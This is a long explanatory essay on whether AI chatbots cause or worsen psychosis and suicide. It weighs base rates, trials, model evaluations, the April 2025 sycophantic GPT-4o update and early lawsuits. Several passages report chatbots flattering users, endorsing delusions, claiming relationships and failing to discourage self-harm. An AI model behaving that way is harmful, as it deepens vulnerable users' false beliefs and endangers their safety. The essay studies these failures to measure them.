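He describes his numbers as very rough guesses, but the argument holds even if they are far off. If 12 million people were prone instead of 18 million, the 10,000 would be one in 150 of the prone users. Some delusions would feature chatbots even if chatbots were harmless, just as earlier delusions featured radios and televisions. In fact, 28 of the Vanderbilt patients had delusions about AI without any documented chatbot use.

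User growth could also explain why the stories multiplied in April and May 2025. Masley points out that ChatGPT's weekly users had roughly doubled around that time, so the number of delusion-prone users would have doubled too. He compares chatbots with YouTube, which also has more than a billion weekly users. He would not be surprised if thousands of them believed that God was speaking to them through recommended videos, and he would think it silly to ask YouTube how it planned to prevent this.

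### Expected deaths and first episodes

Masley's 2.25 million is a prevalence, but estimating how many suicides and first episodes of psychosis to expect requires yearly rates. The World Health Organization (WHO) puts the global suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021 and 9.0 in 2019, according to the International Association for Suicide Prevention's notice *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). For psychotic disorders, a large meta-analysis found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. The table applies these rates to the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February 2026.

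| Event | Rate per 100,000 a year | Expected in a year | Expected in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 9 | 81,000 | 1,560 |
| New psychotic disorder | 26.6 | 239,000 | 4,600 |

The psychosis figure is the less certain of the two. The margin of error in the meta-analysis runs from 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, or 198,000 to 285,000 cases, and rates vary widely between countries. Both expected counts would be a third higher with the 1.2 billion users that OpenAI now reports.

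These numbers are a strong reason not to infer an epidemic from news stories. If newspapers reported one new suicide by a ChatGPT user every week, they would cover about one in 1,560 of the suicides that would occur among users anyway.

However, the 81,000 includes people who used ChatGPT only for recipes or spreadsheets, while most cases in the news involve long and intense exchanges. Suppose that 2% of users, or 18 million people, have exchanges like that, and that their suicide risk is otherwise average. About 1,600 of them would die by suicide in a year, or 31 a week. That is still more than the press reports, but by a much smaller margin, which would shrink further with each detail that a case had to match.

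### Altman's 1,500 a week

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar calculation in an interview with Tucker Carlson in September 2025. He said that roughly 15,000 people worldwide take their own lives each week, and that if 10% of them used ChatGPT, about 1,500 might have talked to it and died anyway (Fortune, 2025). "We probably didn't save their lives," he said, adding that ChatGPT might have "said something better" or been more proactive. The WHO's total of about 720,000 suicides a year is about 13,800 a week, which would lower his estimate to about 1,400.

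Altman calculated his figure by multiplying a share of the world's population by a number of deaths, not by reading conversations. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* obscured this when it reported his fear that up to 1,500 people a week might be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before ending their lives. The multiplication can't show how many discussed suicide, since some of those users may have asked only for help with work.

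Altman's figure of 1,500 also can't show how ChatGPT affected these users. He assumed that users die at the same rate as everyone else, so he would have got the same figure whether the chatbot had prevented many deaths, caused many, or made no difference.

### Adjusting for who the users are

A better expected count divides the users into groups, multiplies the number in each group by that group's rate, and adds up the results:

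expected cases = sum over all groups of (users in the group × the group's yearly rate × years observed)

The expected number of suicides among users depends heavily on where they live. The WHO's regional suicide rates range from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, with Europe and South-East Asia both at 10.1, according to Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025). At the lowest rate, 36,000 of the 900 million users would die by suicide in a year, and at the highest, 103,500 would. OpenAI says that its user numbers have grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia. As the mix of countries changes, the expected number of deaths per million users can rise or fall from year to year without any change in what the chatbot does.

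Sex matters almost as much, because men worldwide die by suicide at about 2.3 times the rate of women. OpenAI estimates from first names that women now account for most usage. If 55% of users were women, the expected number of suicides would fall from 81,000 to about 77,800.

Adjusting for users' ages could raise or lower the expected number of suicides. The rate of 9 per 100,000 covers the whole population, about a quarter of whom are children under 15, who rarely die by suicide and seldom have ChatGPT accounts. Excluding them raises the rate to about 12. But *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, describes users as more likely to be young, and suicide rates in most countries are highest among the old, so the rate for users may be lower than that. Psychosis tends to begin in early adulthood, so a young group of users should have a higher rate of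 new cases than the general population.

Health is the hardest factor to adjust for. Lonely, sleepless or ill people may use chatbots more than others. Suppose 1% of the population has an illness that makes suicide twenty times as likely, but 1.5% of users have it. The expected number of suicides among users would be 8% higher, or about 6,500 more a year, even if the chatbot were harmless.

An adjustment like this has to use measures of people's health from before they started using the chatbot. If a chatbot made some users depressed and a researcher compared them with equally depressed non-users, the comparison would underestimate the harm.

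### How vaccine safety makes the comparison

Vaccine researchers also have to account for coincidence when a campaign reaches millions of people in a few weeks. In *observed-to-expected analysis*, they estimate how many cases would occur by coincidence and compare that number with how many actually occur. *Demonstration of background rates of three conditions of interest* explains that an excess is a signal that may need investigation.

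Before and during the 2009 H1N1 influenza vaccination campaigns, the main worry was Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare condition that causes weakness and sometimes paralysis. The United States had suspended a swine flu vaccination programme in 1976 after reports of the syndrome, and studies later found that the vaccine had raised the risk four- to eightfold in the weeks after injection. According to *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China*, Black and colleagues drew attention to background rates for the 2009 vaccines and estimated them for several conditions.

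Deeks, Lim and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario*, applied the method to the largest vaccination campaign in Canada's history. Earlier Canadian studies had found between 0.97 and 2.32 cases per 100,000 people a year. The campaign reached up to 38% of Ontario's 12.8 million residents, or nearly five million people. Following each of them for six weeks gives about 560,000 years of observation, in which between 6 and 13 people should develop the syndrome by coincidence.

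If the new vaccine had been as dangerous as the one in 1976, it would have caused 42 more cases, for a total of 48 to 55, but doctors and health units reported only seven.

This was good evidence against a repeat of 1976, but much weaker evidence against a small risk. Deeks and colleagues calculated that an effect like the one suspected for some seasonal flu vaccines would have added only six cases, for a total of 12 to 19. If the true expected total were 12, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing seven or fewer. The reporting system may also have missed some patients. Preliminary American data suggested 0.8 extra cases per million vaccinations, though influenza itself may have caused them. In Ontario, that would have been about four extra cases, too few to detect when 6 to 13 were expected anyway.

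False alarms are common too. Li, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods*, tested the approach in four large American health databases. They chose 93 conditions that the vaccines could not plausibly cause and checked how often a comparison with the previous year's rates flagged them. Depending on the vaccine and database, it wrongly flagged 20% to 100% of them. Adjusting for age and sex helped in some cases, but 12 of 13 adjusted analyses still flagged at least 40%. The method seldom missed the artificial risks that the researchers had added to the data, however.

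One reason for the false alarms is that people who have just been vaccinated differ from the general population. For example, they have just seen a doctor, who may have noticed another health problem. Counting background cases from the date of an ordinary medical visit sometimes reduced the errors, especially when the rates were also adjusted for age and sex. A similar comparison for chatbots might count cases among non-users from the week they first searched online for help with a personal problem. Comparing people who confide in a chatbot late at night with the general population would almost guarantee an apparent excess of cases, even if chatbots did no harm.

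The larger obstacle for chatbots is the lack of an observed number. Nobody has a count of suicides or first psychoses among ChatGPT users comparable to Ontario's imperfect count of cases among vaccinated people. Comparing the 36 crises in the Montreal press review with the 81,000 expected suicides would lead to the absurd conclusion that ChatGPT prevents nearly all suicides. Researchers also have no agreed period for counting cases, like the six weeks after an injection. A user might stop sending messages a month before a breakdown, or keep sending them for years without one.

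### What the large numbers leave open

Masley shows that thousands of chatbot-themed delusions could occur without any harm from chatbots, but he doesn't show that the actual number is no higher. A commenter in *LLM induced craziness and base rates*, an online discussion of his post, objected that assuming 10,000 cases "basically assumes the conclusion", because chatbots might instead be reinforcing the delusions of all 2.25 million prone users. The commenter doubted that the real number was anywhere near that high, but pointed out that nobody knew.

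Even if 10,000 were correct, it should be compared with the number of chatbot-themed delusions that would exist if chatbots were harmless, not with 2.25 million. Masley never estimates that number. If it were 5,000, chatbots would have doubled the total, and the 10,000 would still be only one in 225 of the prone users. His point about growth also lacks this estimate. A doubling of users explains a doubling of cases, but OpenAI also released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days for being too sycophantic.

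A base rate also can't explain why a chatbot told a deluded person that the delusion was true. Masley answers that ChatGPT says such things only after a lot of "wrestling", and that anyone who makes that effort has already lost touch with reality. Ms. A's request for "magical realism energy" fits that description, but the London man's transcript contains no sign that he asked for a supportive tone. In *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, Harrison Dupré reports on a Stanford-led analysis of chats from people who had been through delusional spirals. It found that chatbots frequently reinforced the users' beliefs. Like other collections of volunteered logs, these chats can't show how often such conversations occur.

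Masley also suggests that worried readers try the models. This is a poor test, according to *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), a study of how earlier conversation affects a model's replies to delusional beliefs. Short tests can underestimate the danger of some models, while others become safer as the conversation goes on. The study concludes that reinforcing delusions is a preventable failure, because the safer models resisted it. This difference between models is evidence of a fault in some products, but it doesn't show how many people the fault has made ill.

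### People who were already vulnerable

Masley's argument works best for people whose illness would have taken the same course without a chatbot. He thinks many of them would have found similar material through Google, and communities to encourage them. That may be true of some, but it is a guess, and the size of the vulnerable population can't confirm it.

People who are prone to delusions don't have them all the time. Suppose that 10% of Masley's 2.25 million would have an episode in a given year without chatbots, and that chatbots raise this to 11%. That would be 22,500 extra episodes, all in people who were already vulnerable. The large number of vulnerable users makes coincidences more likely, but it also means a small effect could harm many people.

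In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, San Francisco psychiatrist Keith Sakata describes 12 patients admitted to hospital with severe psychotic symptoms after recent, obsessive chatbot use. Many had other risk factors, such as earlier mental illness, drug use or an infection. Sakata says that AI "isn't causing psychosis" but is "accelerating and intensifying the severity". He compares it to cigarettes, which don't give every smoker lung cancer but do raise the risk. The logic is useful, but the evidence doesn't yet support the comparison. Epidemiologists measured the effect of smoking by comparing smokers with non-smokers, while Sakata has 12 patients and no comparison group.

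A chatbot could plausibly make an existing illness worse. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests that a delusion can reinforce itself. Someone who comes to believe they are the Messiah gets excited, stops sleeping, thinks less clearly and becomes more deluded. A chatbot that makes the first odd idea slightly more convincing could start this cycle in a person prone to it. The commenter who objected to Masley's figure of 10,000 adds that a deluded person may take their family's pleas to the chatbot, which then rebuts those pleas. That could make the illness last longer.

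### An excess too small to see

Suppose that using ChatGPT raised the risk of suicide by 5%. Among 900 million users, that would mean 4,050 deaths a year on top of the expected 81,000. Those extra deaths would be only about 0.6% of all suicides worldwide.

A change of that size could easily go unnoticed in global statistics. The WHO's total for suicide deaths rose by 24,000, from 703,000 in 2019 to 727,000 in 2021, although revised data may account for part of the rise. The age-adjusted global rate fell by 35% between 2000 and 2021, while the rate in the Americas rose by 17%, according to a WHO passage quoted in Human Progress' *Global suicide rate dropped significantly between 2000 and 2021*. The global fall averages about 2% a year, equivalent to some 14,500 deaths. An extra 4,050 deaths would slow that decline slightly, and nobody could tell why from the total.

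A small rise in risk would be hard to detect in national figures too. The US Centers for Disease Control counted 47,511 suicides in 2019, 45,979 in 2020 and 48,183 in 2021, all before ChatGPT existed. If a fifth of Americans used ChatGPT and their risk of suicide rose by 5%, the national total would rise by 1%, or about 480 deaths. Between 2019 and 2021, the total changed by three to five times that much from one year to the next.

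A rise in psychosis would be just as hard to detect. Alexander's strict estimate was one case a year per 100,000 people. Even if chatbots caused all of these cases, the rate of new psychotic disorders would rise only from 26.6 to 27.6 per 100,000, well within the meta-analysis's margin of error.

Uncertainty about how many deaths to expect is a bigger problem than chance. In a group with 81,000 expected deaths, chance changes the yearly total by only about 285 in either direction, so an excess of 4,050, or 5%, would be unmistakable if researchers could count the deaths among users and knew precisely how many to expect. But they would need to know the expected number to within a few per cent, and plausible errors about users' sex or health shift that number by 4% to 8%. A 5% fall in risk, which would save about 4,000 lives a year, would be equally hard to detect.

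## Is there evidence that chatbots add to the expected number?

Researchers who don't know precisely how many cases to expect can compare people who use chatbots differently. The strongest comparison is a randomised trial, which assigns people to different chatbots at random. The groups should then start out equally ill, lonely and short of sleep, so a later difference between them probably comes from the chatbot.

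### What the trials measured

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial, which some OpenAI staff considered too small to act on. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

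*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, 2025) paired the month-long trial with data on ordinary ChatGPT use. People in the trial who talked to ChatGPT for longer finished the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how each person had started. This finding drew the most attention, but participants chose how long to talk, so it is a correlation even though it comes from a trial. Someone having a bad month may talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28, far less than Ms. A's night of conversation. The outcomes were loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use, none of which is a diagnosis.

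In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to produce five personalities ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. Warmth made no difference to emotional health, a score that combined depression, anxiety and general well-being. People who discussed personal and emotional topics scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics, which is about the gap between the 50th and the 48th percentile. Comparison with a separate group who talked to the chatbot only once suggests that the emotional conversations had not made people worse and that the political ones had made them slightly better, but people were not randomly assigned to that group.

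The warm versions did make people more attached. Participants felt sadder when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek an AI companion in future. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern in the ratings as a sign that dependency is forming, but it is not a disorder.

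Results on loneliness depend on when researchers measure it and what they compare the chatbot with. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people who had just talked to a companion chatbot were less lonely than a control group, by a moderate 0.4 standard deviations. The benefit may not last two weeks. In a trial of 296 first-year students described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a supportive chatbot did no more to reduce loneliness than writing one sentence a day in a journal, while texting a randomly chosen fellow student did reduce it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of daily chat with three weeks of word games such as Wordle. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming at a follow-up four weeks later.

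None of these trials could have detected an effect on psychosis. The Fang and Kirk trials together followed about 3,000 people for four weeks. At the general rate of 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 people a year, one would expect 0.06 cases among them, or 0.12 if chatbots doubled the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% rise, a trial would need to follow two groups of roughly 295,000 people each for a year.

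Researchers also have a duty to remove the dangers they find. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) piloted a five-day trial of relationship advice at Google DeepMind with 119 people. The model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions. The 992 people in the main trial therefore talked to a safer chatbot than the one in the pilot.

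### What flattery does to judgment

Smaller effects on belief are easier to test. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) began by comparing 11 language models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than the human advisers did. They also took the writer's side in about half of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

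The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. After one short chat, those who got the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. The effects were larger in two further experiments with imagined quarrels, and they did not depend on whether participants believed the reply came from a person or a machine. This is good evidence that flattery from a chatbot changes judgment. However, the participants came from the general population, and the judgment was about who had behaved badly in an argument.

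A delusional spiral would also require the effect to build up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,364 Americans over three weeks. Three groups discussed personal problems with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, and a fourth group used no chatbot. People who used the sycophantic chatbot became a little less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people.

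The flattered participants' certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. They were surer of their views than participants whose chatbot argued with them, but not significantly surer than those with the neutral one. Part of the effect in Cheng's experiments may therefore come from the comparison group. In the two experiments with imagined quarrels, the non-sycophantic reply sided with the people who thought the participant was wrong, which could have lowered that group's confidence. Ibrahim's result counts against the idea that a few weeks of flattery push a typical user towards fixed false beliefs. It is weaker evidence about people prone to delusions, and about chatbots with a memory, since those in the trial kept no record of earlier conversations.

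Theoretical work explains how a chatbot could cause a delusional spiral. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates every belief correctly by Bayes' rule but becomes confident of something false because the chatbot favours messages that agree with the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) pairs a similar model with an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Evidence that agreed with their guesses made them more certain but no closer to the rule. These results make a spiral plausible in people with no mental illness, but they can't show how often one occurs.

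### Heavy use, and which came first

Studies that follow ordinary users can last longer than trials. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. People who kept using it for companionship tended to report lower well-being, apparently because they had less contact with other people. But the researchers asked about companionship differently in the two surveys, which makes the answers harder to compare.

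Other observational studies have found conflicting results. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how chatbots respond to very attached users, cites several that link companion chatbots to loneliness and two in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this literature, describes harms such as dependency as documented in some groups of users but "not yet quantified as population-level causal effects". None of these studies counted new cases of psychosis.

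The main difficulty is reverse causation, in which the illness leads to the chatbot use. People who are becoming psychotic or depressed often sleep badly and withdraw from friends, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, point out that people with psychiatric diagnoses are lonelier and more isolated than others, which inclines them to chat longer and more often.

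An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a harmless chatbot has a million users, 266 of whom will develop a psychotic disorder this year. In the months before they fall ill, 20% of those 266 become heavy users, compared with 2% of everyone else. There would then be about 20,000 heavy users, 53 of whom fall ill, a rate of 265 per 100,000. Among the other 980,000 users, the rate would be 22 per 100,000. Heavy users would be about twelve times as likely to develop a psychotic disorder, even though the chatbot caused none of the cases.

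Better designs can separate the two explanations:

- A trial could offer a random half of heavy users a tool that limits late-night chatting, then compare the sleep and symptoms of the two halves.
- A cohort study could record symptoms and sleep before people start using a chatbot heavily, and then ignore any use in the months before they fall ill. Early signs of psychosis can last more than a year, so the ignored period would have to be long.
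- A natural experiment could use a change that reaches everyone at once, such as a new model, because a user's health has no influence on when it arrives.

Self-controlled designs compare each person with themselves at other times. This removes fixed differences between people, such as family history, but a period of heavy chatbot use may still be an early symptom of illness.

### National trends and the April 2025 update

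No national study appears to have tested whether chatbots have increased psychosis admissions or suicides since 2022. Comparing rates before and after that year would provide only weak evidence, because services, drug use and recording practices also change, and the pandemic was still having effects when ChatGPT appeared. A more useful study would test whether rates changed more in the regions or age groups that took up chatbots fastest.

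OpenAI's update to GPT-4o provides a sharper test. The company released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it was too sycophantic. For a few days, healthy and ill users alike got a more flattering chatbot, much as they would in a trial. If flattery causes psychosis, cases per user should have risen soon after 25 April and fallen once the update was gone. The fall, which would amount to a dechallenge for a whole population, would be more informative than the rise. Growth in the number of users can increase the number of cases, but it can't explain a rise in cases per user that reverses when the flattery stops.

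Nobody has published that count, and the effect would probably not have shown up in hospital records. Suppose ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and the update was in use for four days. About 1,460 of those users would have developed a psychotic disorder in that time anyway. A 50% rise would have added 730 cases worldwide, which doctors would have diagnosed over the following weeks and months. If a tenth of the 1.4 million people in the Danish region used ChatGPT, the expected number there would have been 0.4 cases and the excess 0.2.

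OpenAI is better placed to investigate. If it still has a sample of conversations from that spring, it could run its current detection software on them and publish the weekly share of users showing signs of psychosis. The results would need careful interpretation, because a more encouraging chatbot might lead people who were already deluded to say more about their delusions. The versions of GPT-4o before and after the update were also fairly sycophantic, so the comparison would be between more and less flattery.

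Existing data can't replace such a count because user numbers were growing fast, as Masley noted, and ChatGPT's memory had also changed. Two weeks before the update, OpenAI had begun letting the chatbot draw on all of a paying user's past conversations, which could help a false belief last from one day to the next. In Kirk's trial, memory made no difference to emotional or social health. Akbulut and colleagues found that most changes in how people related to the chatbot came from repeated use, whether or not it remembered them. But neither trial specifically recruited people at risk of psychosis.

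Press attention also makes the number of published cases hard to interpret. In early May 2025 magazines began to describe users with spiritual delusions about ChatGPT, and relatives who read such stories could recognise a pattern and contact a journalist. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, the Montreal review of news coverage, Chung, Bernier and Hudon found that 51 of 60 articles included calls for regulation. The number of published cases probably depends on lawsuits and proposed laws as well as on how many people become ill. We would expect a surge of stories after April 2025 whether or not the update had harmed people.

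### How models respond to delusional messages

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026), Shen and colleagues tested directly whether chatbots endorse delusions. They gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements typical of psychosis and 79 neutral ones of similar length, and two clinicians rated how appropriate the replies were. With GPT-5, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 9 times as high for the psychotic statements as for the neutral ones, compared with 14 times for GPT-4o and 43 times for the free version.

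GPT-5's result is an odds ratio of 9, which Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes as nine times the rate, but odds and rates differ. If 5% of replies to neutral statements fell short, that odds ratio would mean about 32% of replies to psychotic statements did, roughly six times the rate. The margins of error are also wide, from 18 to 113 for the free version and from 4 to 21 for GPT-5. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* notes that these ranges overlap, although a direct comparison found GPT-5 better than the free version.

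Tests that use single messages leave out the long conversations that worry psychiatrists most. For *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues therefore created a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played "Lee", a depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation, and GPT-5 played along. They gave five models none, part or all of this conversation before a set of test messages. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse as the conversation grew longer, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer. People rated the replies, which is a strength, but all the results are based on one fictional man. The study also tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024, so it provides no direct evidence about the April 2025 update.

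*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who said chatbots had harmed them. The researchers stopped each conversation at successive points, asked a different model to write the next reply, and had another model judge whether the reply showed any of 16 worrying or protective behaviours. The table gives the share of replies that showed worrying behaviours from each of four groups.

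| | Delusional | Sycophantic | Claiming a relationship | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 62.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 35.5% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% | 11.1% | under 1% |

Newer models did not always do better. The older GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies 32.3% of the time, less often than GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 64.1% of the time. A small Qwen model had one of the lowest rates of delusional replies but discouraged harm in only 5% of the relevant cases, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, failures to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

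Moore and colleagues chose passages because they contained the behaviours in question, so the 86.2% does not mean that most of what ChatGPT says is delusional. This selection also explains why GPT-4o scored lower when they tested it again. According to Stanford's project page, the original chatbots may have had memories or hidden instructions that the test left out, so the test could also understate what happens in real use. The judging model agreed with human raters 77.9% of the time, so some of GPT-5.4's 15.6% may be judging errors.

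Simulated users give even less information about frequency. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) turned 18 reported cases into 2,160 simulated scenarios, and a model classified 37% of the chatbot replies as making matters worse. Software wrote the users' messages to follow the course of a worsening illness, so the 37% can't be applied to the public. Results also go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour completely reversed between two tests run two months apart through the same access point.

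To estimate from any of these tests how many people chatbots make ill, researchers would need to know how many users send such messages and how often a bad reply makes someone worse. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, warn that transcripts can't show how often that happens, because two people can write similar words in very different states of mind. They want researchers to link donated transcripts to health records and to ask users after a conversation how certain they feel and how they slept.

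Chat logs contain some evidence of a feedback loop between chatbots and users with delusions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed about 390,000 messages from people with delusional spirals. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the sequence of messages better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot, which is evidence that the chatbots were not merely echoing these users. However, this evidence comes from the order of messages in conversations that went badly, and a user whose illness was getting worse for other reasons might produce a similar sequence.

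### Benefits, and harms that never happened

The net effect of chatbots also depends on the people they help. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 of them volunteered that it had kept them from suicide. These accounts deserve the same treatment as accounts of harm, so someone who accepts a family's word that a chatbot caused a death has little reason to dismiss them. Still, each account describes what one student believes would have happened without Replika, the students had chosen to use it, and the survey had no comparison group.

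The evidence is stronger for chatbots designed to support mental health. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 977 university students to a conversational AI programme, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. The AI programme reduced anxiety more than either alternative, and the advantage remained three months later. It also reduced depression compared with the waiting list. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell over a semester among participants with and without the AI tool, but it fell faster among those who had it.

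Such results don't necessarily apply to ChatGPT, since a therapy programme has a narrower purpose and Kirk found no benefit from a month of emotional conversations with a general model. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) made the right comparison in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. But with about 60 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

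A prevented harm leaves almost no record. If a person talks to a chatbot at night, feels calmer and goes to sleep, there is no hospital visit for a psychiatrist to write up and no injury to sue over. The person may never know that they would otherwise have come to harm. If chatbots prevented two suicides for every one they caused, case reports and lawsuits would still include only the deaths. Only a comparison of rates could reveal the lives saved or show a net harm.

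### Bradford Hill's considerations

In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who had helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, listed nine things to consider before deciding that an association is causal. He thought none could settle the question alone, and he did not intend them as a checklist. The table applies them to chatbots and psychosis.

| Consideration | Question | Evidence |
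|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the relative risk large? | Nobody has measured it |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Case reports and both hospital studies describe patients who got worse, but without comparison groups |
| Specificity | Does the exposure lead to one distinctive illness? | Weak, since psychosis has many causes and delusions about AI also occur without chatbot use |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | In some cases, but early symptoms may precede heavy use |
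| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more illness? | Heavy use goes with loneliness and dependence, possibly because lonely people use chatbots more |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes: flattery shifts judgment, and many models endorse delusions |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit other knowledge? | Yes, though the absence of a visible national rise also fits a small effect or none |
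| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | Yes for judgment and attachment, but untested for psychosis |
| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | In *folie à deux*, one person takes on another's delusion |

The evidence is strongest on plausibility and analogy, which are also the easiest kinds of support to find. Wakefield, too, proposed a mechanism, involving the gut, for his false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. The case that chatbots worsen existing delusions is stronger than the case that they create delusions in healthy people, because it requires a smaller effect from the chatbot and most of the documented patients were already unwell. The case that chatbots add to suicides is weaker still. Logs and tests show that chatbots sometimes fail people in danger, but no study has compared deaths among users with deaths among similar non-users, and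 some users report the opposite effect.

Hill's case against cigarettes relied heavily on strength and gradient. Smokers died of lung cancer at many times the rate of non-smokers, and the rate rose with the number of cigarettes they smoked. No one has yet measured how the rate of psychosis in chatbot users compares with the rate in non-users, or whether it rises with heavier use.

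## What kind of evidence is a lawsuit?

Even without a measured relative risk, American courts already have to handle dozens of suits about whether a chatbot injured a particular person. A suit can go through several stages, and each establishes something different:

| Stage | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Complaint | What the person suing (the plaintiff) alleges |
| Motion to dismiss | Whether the allegations, if true, would give the plaintiff a legal claim |
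| Discovery | What each side's documents, data and witnesses contain |
| Expert hearing | Whether an expert's method is sound enough for a jury to hear |
| Verdict | What a jury finds more likely than not about this plaintiff |
| Settlement | That both sides preferred an agreement to a trial |

As of early December 2026, no suit blaming a chatbot for psychosis or suicide appears to have reached a verdict. Most of what the public knows from these suits comes from complaints, which lawyers write to persuade and which no jury has tested.

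### Where the main cases stand

The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports her allegation that his mental health declined severely soon after he began using the app. The company asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots say. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the company's claim that courts have "consistently applied the First Amendment" to dismiss suits over allegedly harmful speech, including speech said to have caused a minor's suicide.

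In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the suit go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. According to a news report carried by MTSU (Middle Tennessee State University), she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output. Futurism reports that she dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress.

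A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Conway decided only that Garcia could try to prove that the app had defects and that it had caused the boy's death. She wrote that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", but she did not find that either claim was true.

No jury heard the evidence in Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google, because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because winning in court would cost more than settling. The settlement is therefore poor evidence about what caused the death.

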